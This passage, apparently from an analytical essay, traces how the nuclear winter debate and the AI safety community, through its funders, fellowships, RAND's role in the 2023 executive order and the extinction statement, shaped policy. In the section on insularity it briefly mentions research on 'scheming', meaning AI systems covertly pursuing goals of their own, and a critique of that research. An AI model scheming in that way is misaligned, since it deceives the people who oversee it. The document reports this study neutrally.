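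Their baseline case was a war of 5,000 megatons, somewhat less than half the explosive power of the two countries' strategic weapons. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review of the scientific and policy literature, reports that the model predicted land temperatures of about −20°C a month after the war and below-average temperatures for 300 days. It also reports that critics objected that the model had only one dimension, left out climate feedbacks and treated the removal of smoke by rain too crudely. Not all of these problems could be fixed with the tools of the time. In the mid-1980s a National Academies committee found that global models could not yet include in detail the cloud processes that remove most of the smoke.

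### The launch and the inescapable conclusion

The public heard about nuclear winter before most scientists could read the paper, which appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983. Sagan, already famous from television, described it in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, and he and the biologist Paul Ehrlich presented the findings around the start of November. Soviet scientists said they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*.

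In the abstract, the scientists called their results "necessarily imprecise", because the possible wars varied widely and many physical quantities were uncertain. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan (1983) drew "one apparently inescapable conclusion" from the same findings: governments had to cut the world's arsenals to a small percentage of their size as fast as possible. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe between 500 and 2,000 warheads.

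Sagan reasonably argued for acting on an uncertain result, because if the threshold existed and governments ignored it, the mistake could not be corrected. But the estimated threshold depended on how much smoke each city would produce, which was one of the least certain quantities in the study. Presenting the study to the public with a disarmament plan also gave officials who disliked the plan a reason to distrust the science.

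### From winter to something milder

Other scientists soon replaced the column of air with three-dimensional models. An early study, *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, partly supported TTAPS. Covey, Schneider and Thompson simulated a thick layer of smoke that stayed over the northern mid-latitudes for one to three weeks. They found that temperatures in the middle of the continents could fall well below freezing within days, in any season. This result depended on the amount of smoke, which they had assumed.

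Two of the three, Thompson and Schneider, then revised their earlier result. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), they argued that the cooling would be much milder than TTAPS had estimated, more like autumn than winter, and that the climatic effects were very unlikely to cause human extinction. In their newer calculations, the oceans supplied heat and rain removed more of the smoke. They still expected serious damage. Haas expected an epistemic community to revise its own findings in this way.

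A milder cooling could still kill enormous numbers of people, because crops fail long before the ground freezes. The word "winter" drew attention to temperature, although crop losses mattered more. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported an estimate by the ecologist Mark Harwell that the indirect effects of a nuclear war might kill between one and four billion people, mostly by starvation. He expected more deaths in India, where the monsoon would fail, than in the United States and the Soviet Union combined.

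The better climate models also did not settle how cold it would get. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), published in *Nature*, showed that the available smoke estimates allowed for anything from minor to massive effects. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues, the original team, maintained that the many corrections since 1983 had largely cancelled out, so the predicted effects had changed little. Models from the early 1990s still gave average land cooling of 10 to 20°C after a large war.

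### What politicians did with it

Congress held hearings on nuclear winter and ordered the Pentagon to report on it. In 1985 the Pentagon replied that the possible climate effects only strengthened the basic aim of American policy, preventing nuclear war. It rejected the idea that fear of nuclear winter would restrain Soviet leaders enough for the United States to relax its own deterrent.

Reagan used nuclear winter to justify his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from missiles, while Sagan used it to argue against relying on such shields. Soviet officials cited it against the American idea of a limited nuclear war. Leon Gouré, a political scientist who testified to Congress in 1984, said the only policy implication Soviet sources drew from nuclear winter was that Washington should accept all of Moscow's arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that it had affected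 Soviet strategy or civil defence.

Opponents emphasized the doubts just as strongly. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer", although he did not deny that cooling was possible and argued only that nobody could know how much. In November 1986, a few months after Thompson and Schneider's article, Seitz (1986), in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, told readers of the *Wall Street Journal* that the theory had been discredited. Those readers could easily have concluded that there would be no climatic catastrophe, although Thompson and Schneider had still found a smaller one.

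Scouras and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether either superpower changed its nuclear policy or strategy because of nuclear winter. Some of the scientists credit it with helping to end the Cold War or shrink the arsenals, a claim the reviewers call particularly speculative. Research on nuclear winter had almost stopped by 1994.

### Where the modelling stands

In 2007, scientists studied nuclear winter again, using climate models that included the oceans. They found that a war between India and Pakistan would cool the world by an average of 1.25°C for several years and cut rainfall by a tenth. Some of them also simulated a large war between the United States and Russia with a modern model, and found cooling of 7 or 8°C.

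In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, simulated the India-Pakistan war and found no nuclear winter. An earlier group had simulated the same war with the same climate model and found 1.6°C of cooling. The Los Alamos team assumed less fuel and no firestorm, so less soot reached the stratosphere in its simulation. The earlier group replied that the simulated fire was not typical of a densely populated city.

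Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that such disputes follow institutional interests. University scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, have played it down. The pattern is real, but a 2020 study from the Livermore weapons laboratory fits it badly. It found that smoke would rise higher and cool the climate more than Los Alamos had estimated, though for a shorter time than the earlier group thought. Recent work predicting severe effects has received money from Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has also paid for much research on AI risk.

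In 2021 Congress asked for an independent assessment, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee reviewed existing research but did no modelling of its own, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit. It proposed four wars for future studies to use, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, because many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful weapons that no longer exist. It did not estimate how cold any of these wars would make the world, explaining that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the effect on food supplies and is especially large for the fires and for human behaviour. It recommended that scientists run competing models on the same inputs, as climate researchers already do, to find out where the results diverge.

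According to Ross, existing studies largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get there. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

### A treaty from one model, an argument from the other

The quality of the evidence does not explain why only the strategists' model became law. TTAPS made physical claims that other scientists could check and correct, and many did. The strategists were predicting how frightened leaders would behave in a war that had never happened, and had no comparable way to check those predictions.

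Their model was much easier to negotiate over because it focused on one kind of weapon, which neither country had yet built in large numbers and whose big radars satellites could see. Sagan's remedy required both superpowers to give up most of their warheads to get below a threshold that nobody could locate. According to Scouras and colleagues, officials lost interest mainly because the Cold War ended, but also partly because such remedies were impractical and science had been mixed with politics.

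The strategists also had more than a decade to win people over, and some had government jobs. Sagan appealed to the public within weeks of the first announcement, which got him hearings in Congress but also made him easy to dismiss as a campaigner. His finding also did not force governments to choose between policies. They all said already that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, so each could treat a worse catastrophe as another reason for its existing policy.

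The ABM Treaty gave the strategists' model legal force, but the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after President George W. Bush argued that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states". The model assumed two adversaries with enormous arsenals and did not account for an enemy with a handful of missiles.

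## The AI safety community, its funders and its opponents in Washington

The strategists behind the ABM Treaty had their own institute, a shared vocabulary and, eventually, jobs in government. The AI safety community acquired all three faster, largely because a few very rich donors paid for them. By late 2023, people whose work these donors supported were helping to draft an executive order on AI and working in the offices of the senators who led on AI. Two years later, President Trump's AI adviser called the network a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

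### How the community makes and spreads knowledge

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who later went to prison for fraud, was giving away money through the FTX Future Fund, a foundation, with much of it going to people worried about advanced AI. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, had been running into such people at events in Berkeley for years. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they were a tight cluster outside the mainstream and that she wanted to see how so much money would affect their influence.

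Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began with the fund's grants, then observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and competitions. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), they argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community. Its members draw on effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that priority should go to preventing catastrophes that would cut off humanity's long-run future. Ahmed and her colleagues use "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas did, to mean people who share values and ways of producing knowledge, whether or not governments recognise them as experts.

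According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the project, the researchers studied four sites: web forums together with career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

The website 80,000 Hours brings people into AI safety through career advice. It ranks causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and its job board includes positions at AI companies and in government. In Ahmed's account, the site told readers that everybody was working on AI ethics and nobody on existential risk, so a newcomer could do more good working on the latter. She objected in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, that the cause was no longer neglected once the money arrived. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared AI safety with two other effective altruist causes, neglected tropical diseases and cultured meat.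 They argue that claims to technical expertise, made through rankings and measurements, are central to how effective altruists justify where they send money.

On the forums, researchers publish without peer review and build quickly on each other's posts. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on events such as the arrival of human-level AI, and the community's polling organisations give journalists and officials figures on what the public fears. Sponsors offer prizes for the best answers to questions they choose, which draws in people who would not otherwise have taken an interest. Grants can have the same effect. The FTX fund paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and Ahmed found that they thought of it as just another grant.

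These activities reinforce each other. A forecast that dangerous AI is near makes research on it look urgent. Funders pay for more of that research, the career site directs people into it, and later forecasters read the resulting papers. Each step is reasonable, but an early mistake can pass through this cycle several times before anyone with a reason to doubt it sees it.

Ahmed says the community uses foundations, think tanks and polls as other movements always have, and most of the members she interviewed struck her as earnest. She is more troubled by poor disclosure. When the tobacco industry pays for research, scientists have to say so, but she and her colleagues found forum posts advising people to play down their links to effective altruism.

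She is not a neutral observer, since she previously worked at the AI Now Institute and regards the fear of extinction as largely speculative. Her paper appeared in a special issue co-edited by Jenna Burrell, who places herself in the AI ethics community. The issue's contributors reviewed one another's work, a milder form of the habit the paper describes. Still, people inside the AI safety community have since made many of the same complaints.

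### The community's argument about its own insularity

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* sets out the complaints at length. Transformer is an AI news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

The researchers had good reasons to leave the universities. No computer science department can afford to train the largest models, conferences take months to publish a paper, and federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. So the community built its own training programmes and places to publish, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members also live together or date each other. To join the Alignment Forum, one of its main venues, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment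 professionally is not enough. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They told him that they were busy, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

Researchers who share a fear may find what they expect to find. A paper described in Transformer makes this criticism of research on "scheming", meaning AI systems that covertly pursue goals of their own. It compares the research with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when enthusiasts read too much into ambiguous behaviour. It also notes that most of the scheming papers were written by a small, overlapping group of people who all expect very powerful AI soon. The paper treats scheming as a serious risk and calls for better evidence of it.

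The usual review system also has faults. Reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do their reviews. AI companies can be biased toward favorable claims about AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard there than claims about its harms. But officials gain less from speed than researchers do, because a researcher can correct a mistaken post the following week, while a mistaken law usually stays in force until there are enough votes to repeal it.

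*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) starts from Ahmed's observation that members of the AI safety community rely heavily on trust and reputation. As a remedy, it proposes a code under which researchers would share their materials publicly and disclose the results of adversarial tests, so that outsiders could challenge their claims. Researchers who publish mainly for their friends have little reason to adopt such a code unless their funders insist on it.

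Members also disagree about whether to address the public at all. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts in the field what big mistakes the community had made. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that they complained most about overly theoretical arguments and insularity. Daniel Filan, one of the 17, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

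Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, wants the AI safety community to ally with people who worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. He argues that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. The commentator Anton Leicht expects such a coalition to drop existential risk. He would rather protect the community's reputation for expertise, which he considers one of its main assets. A 2025 poll by Seismic put existential risk last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Both sides can cite this result, McCoy's as proof that the cause needs allies and Leicht's as a sign that those allies would abandon existential risk first.

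Even MIRI, which for decades treated mass persuasion as a distraction, now campaigns in public. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026.

### From a foundation's grants to a senator's office

Until recently, the community relied mainly on people inside government. Its best-documented route begins with Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

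The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes an early example. Between 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that had almost no other funding. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the Biden White House in March 2021. He brought in a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep those restrictions.

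The documents show a less troubling connection than this chain suggests. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he was in office, but the government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his time there. Buchanan says he complied with all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner concedes that donors often choose people who already agree with them. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

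The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which a former CSET employee co-founded, turned such placements into a regular programme. It trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to a profile in the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The government needs such people. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, points out in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that fewer than 1 percent of people with new AI doctorates enter government. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

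In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's inquiry into AI, and his three main lieutenants on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two committees that were developing AI rules. Critics feared that the network would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

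Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project on Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and has donors who "span the ideological spectrum". It also said that the host offices decide what the fellows do.

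The claim about donors is hard to check. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles US tax filings, lists eleven funders that gave Horizon about $30 million between 2022 and 2024.

| Funder | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | $11,837,990 | 2023 |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7,527,232 | 2024 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6,451,344 | 2022 |
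| Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program | $3,398,603 | 2024 |
| Seven others together | $859,741 | 2022–2024 |

Moskovitz and Tuna supplied nearly two-fifths of the total through their foundation, Good Ventures. The next three funders run donor-advised funds, which let people give to charity without being named in the filings. More than half of Horizon's money came through these three, and the original donors could be almost anyone, including Moskovitz and Tuna. The Examiner reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to get started, but the list shows only $100,000 from an organization with that name, so most of the seed money probably came by another route.

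Horizon also makes grants. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress, which also places technologists in Congress.

It is harder to find out what the fellows did with their access. The Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, another researched them at the Commerce Department, and both received offers to stay on. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill that would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it. Some fellows, however, have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI and heavy regulation.

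Horizon could be as neutral as it says and still affect policy. A congressional office that gets a free specialist in AI and biotechnology can take on a bill about dangerous models more easily than a bill about hiring software, even if the specialist never argues for either. Horizon also recruits partly from the effective altruism community. The advertisement for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* appeared on effective altruism's opportunities board and offered access to a network of more than 85 fellows and alumni.

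### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Matheny left the White House in 2022 and now runs RAND, where Wohlstetter had worked on second-strike capability. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. That October, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming executive action.

President Biden's executive order on AI required companies that built the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Politico reported in December that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for the section with these requirements. A RAND spokesman said RAND had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) also carried his statement that RAND's job was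 to do research on critical topics and share it.

The most detailed accusations come from an opponent, Senator Ted Cruz. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he demanded that Matheny explain RAND's part in the order. Cruz pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, had made to a Senate subcommittee. He also noted that Matheny was a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic and sat on Horizon's board.

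Some of the letter is unreliable. Cruz calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and he presents the order as part of a plan to censor Americans. The six matching recommendations are weaker evidence than they appear. Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed the order, and RAND may already have been helping with the draft. If so, the match would show only that RAND's advice was consistent.

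Even by the spokesman's modest account, RAND's experts got ideas into a document that bound companies, which is the highest level of influence described in the opening section. They may not have changed anyone's mind, since the White House had asked for their help. Biden's order was also easy to undo. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, whereas the ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, partly because leaving it required a formal withdrawal.

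### Industry's networks and the totals in circulation

Other wealthy people were using the same methods. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of staff in Biden's science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is more than twice what Horizon received in three years, though the companies also lobbied on many issues besides AI.

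Venture capitalists have organised as well. The Daily Herald profiled a supper club of technology investors and executives, led by Jacob Helberg, which later took money from Peter Thiel's venture firm. The group helped draft and promote the law that ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Thiel has also funded the AI safety community. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that he was once MIRI's lead donor, and that he became DeepMind's first investor after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders.

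Under Trump, investors gained formal positions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and co-chair of his council of science advisers. In *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), the watchdog group Revolving Door Project counted one scientist among the council's first thirteen appointees.

In November 2025 Sacks claimed that effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traces much of their money to a few donors, chiefly Open Philanthropy, and puts the total at more than $1 billion. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought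 that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Open Philanthropy answered that it supports nonpartisan work on both the risks and the benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, argued more convincingly that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the risks the billionaires talk about. If the donors had bought public opinion, voters should be worried about extinction, but the Seismic poll found that they worry about it least. Weiss-Blatt's narrower point, that a small circle of donors pays for most of the field, is much stronger, and Transformer, which depends on the largest of them for money, agrees with it.

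The totals measure different things, though people have used them interchangeably. Weiss-Blatt's figure had risen to about $2.9 billion by October 2026, but it combines money already spent with money projected for later. A report by the Bull Moose Project gives $5.9 billion spent and a further $37.8 billion pledged by a network around Coefficient Giving. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's presentation of these numbers deceptive. Coefficient's website, under its old name of Open Philanthropy, lists programmes on farm animals, global health and scientific research, so a total for everything its donors give would be a poor measure of their AI funding. Transformer's much narrower count puts Coefficient's giving to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI at more than $205 million since January 2024.

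Figures for political spending are also hard to compare. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by AI executives and venture capitalists, had reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026 and claimed to have raised $140 million. The Bull Moose Project says donors on the safety side have given $611 million, but that sum combines contributions to candidates, almost all of them Democrats, with grants to advocacy and safety organisations. It therefore covers a whole movement's funding and is not comparable to the $140 million claimed by a single election fund.

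The researchers who work on AI ethics say they have the least money. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue with Burrell, told Hendrix that groups linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and he doubted that his own side's research would ever be as well funded. Campos and Schiff still call the AI ethics community's success in policy unusual for such a young field, because most governments' AI strategies contain long sections on ethics. The community achieved this without a billionaire donor as generous as Moskovitz, though those sections commit governments to less than a reporting requirement does.

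### Why the community lost ground

By Haas's reasoning, a community with so many experts in government should have been hard to dislodge. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis comparing the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, Kalish (2025) asks why it still failed to gain lasting influence in either country. Kalish argues that it had many features of an epistemic community but that competition between the great powers limited what it could achieve. The Biden administration was receptive at first. Political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and the wish to deploy AI for strategic advantage then pushed safety aside. In China, the state backed ethical principles for AI and gave some of the experts an institutional role, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

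The explanation fits Trump's first moves. He issued an order in January 2025 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and an AI Action Plan followed in July (House Science Committee, 2026). According to the committee's briefing paper, the plan matches many recommendations in an earlier congressional report that the Democrat Ted Lieu helped to produce, including the advancement of AI evaluations. Safety testing continued under the new president in a form that officials could present as helping American industry.

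People on both sides of the AI policy debate appeal to rivalry with China, so that rivalry cannot fully explain the policies adopted. Buchanan defended his work as keeping the United States ahead of China. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, says that warnings of doom will make America fall behind. Who held office decided which version of the argument prevailed. The Biden administration restricted chip sales in the name of this competition, and the Trump administration rescinded a rule restricting them while still competing with China.

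The AI safety community's own choices made it vulnerable to a change of government. Campos and Schiff contrast it with the climate and animal welfare movements, which presented their causes as social problems early on, while AI safety remained an elite project focused on a technical problem. An elite project can move quickly when officials are sympathetic, but it has few voters to defend it when they leave. The community had also made enemies in both parties. Transformer cites a Politico article in which a former Biden official said that people in Silicon Valley place effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

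Kalish's verdict on China may be too harsh or premature. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that a small group of Chinese scientists began raising concerns in the late 2010s. After some of them joined international meetings and signed the 2023 statement on extinction, well-connected advocates created a national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, to take part in global discussions. Carnegie adds that safety still ranks below economic growth. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that joint U.S.–China research on AI governance intensified even as cooperation between the two governments broke down. Researchers can agree about risks for years without either government acting on them.

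A harder test of the thesis came in September 2026, when the Trump administration told federal agencies, in an executive order, to call AI "Super Intelligence". The phrase is nearly the title of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which did more than any other to make the community's fears widely known. The resemblance means little, because the administration uses the phrase for all AI, not just for systems more capable than people. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the order also left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

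The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed the same day, has more substance. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Campos and Schiff list independent auditing among the measures the safety movement has promoted, so an administration whose own adviser had denounced the movement asked for one of its measures. The commitments are voluntary, and the resemblance does not show that the movement's experts persuaded anyone. But the accord does show that competition with China has not shut out safety measures altogether, contrary to a strong reading of Kalish.

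## The 2023 extinction statement and the British safety summit

The AI safety community worked mainly through grants and job placements in Washington, but in Europe it gained considerable influence through a single sentence warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Between March and November 2023, that warning passed from open letters into speeches by the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister. It then helped to set the agenda of a summit in England, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on AI risk that did not include the word "extinction".

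### From a pause to a single sentence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, opened the campaign on 22 March with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The institute also warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", and called for new regulators, audits and liability for harm. The first footnote cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper on the dangers of language models co-written by Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, so the 2023 text drew on both the AI safety and the AI ethics communities.

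No lab paused. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 early signatories and heard back from 37 (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Respondents signed to get the attention of regulators or the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. The sample is small and self-selected, but it is enough to show that a signature reveals little about what the signatory believes.

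On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that he wanted a short statement to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and how to prevent them. He thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message.

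### What the signatories agreed to

Everyone who signed the statement endorsed a claim about priorities. The claim presupposes some risk of extinction but does not specify how large the risk is, how extinction would happen or what anyone should do to prevent it. A researcher who expected an AI system to seize power within ten years and wanted a worldwide ban could sign alongside one who thought the danger remote, worried mostly about engineered viruses and wanted more research grants. The short preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted was more than twice as long as the statement, did not answer these questions either.

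The comparison with nuclear war was also easy to misread. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contained the phrase "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which turns a claim about how much attention the risk deserves into one about its size. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had signed the statement, was surprised by the headlines. Two days later, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had meant that AI belonged "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

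There was still a good reason to want a long list of names. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The Center for AI Safety said in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. One vague sentence suited that purpose, but it is much less useful to an official who needs to know why the signatories are worried. A professor of AI complained in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk," we need to clarify how it could happen* that such wording was bound to cause alarm unless its drafters spelled out their concerns.

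Lazar, Howard and Narayanan went further in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI would need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee, and argued that, if so, harms already under way should come first. Progress since 2023 has weakened that premise. They also objected to the executives who signed, comparing them to "Prometheans" who want to profit from fire and be trusted as firefighters. They argued that rules against rogue AI could strengthen the companies asking for them.

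### One sentence, two policies

Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read out the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament on 13 September in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She then asked members to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, and called for a global scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change. She also offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to help them train more models.

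Six weeks later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence in support of a different policy. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test models. He also told people not to lose sleep over extinction, which some experts thought would never happen. The signatories had not agreed on a remedy, so von der Leyen and Sunak could each propose their own.

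In their review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite von der Leyen's speech as a sign that the catastrophe narrative is already "materializing in policy decisions". The speech is weak evidence for that because, although she repeated the warning, the main law she attached to it was already more than two years old. The review includes a better example, a Californian safety bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft but the governor vetoed.

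### How Britain's taskforce changed its purpose

Britain is harder to dismiss, because policy did change there. In March 2023 ministers published a white paper on AI regulation that put existential risk among the "high impact but low probability" dangers that a central team would monitor. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) welcomed its inclusion. On 24 April ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* mentions safety repeatedly but is mostly about "sovereign" capabilities, faster productivity growth and pilot projects in public services.

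That same month Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in the *Financial Times* that a race to build "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. On 18 June the government put him in charge of the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* now listed safety research before an international summit that autumn as a key focus for the coming months. The budget remained £100 million. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and other AI companies, and he agreed to sell his holdings in any that built foundation models.

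Sunak had heard the argument from the companies too. On 24 May, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). He and the executives issued a joint statement, quoted by UKTN (2023), that listed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Six days later, the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, which all three executives signed.

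### The boundary around frontier AI

By September the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and officials had decided that the summit would deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The phrase had become prominent in policy only that summer. In July Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies published a proposal for regulating "frontier AI", which they defined as highly capable foundation models that might pose severe risks to public safety. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that had worked on the proposal, presented it to Sunak's advisers in Downing Street. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched a Frontier Model Forum the same month.

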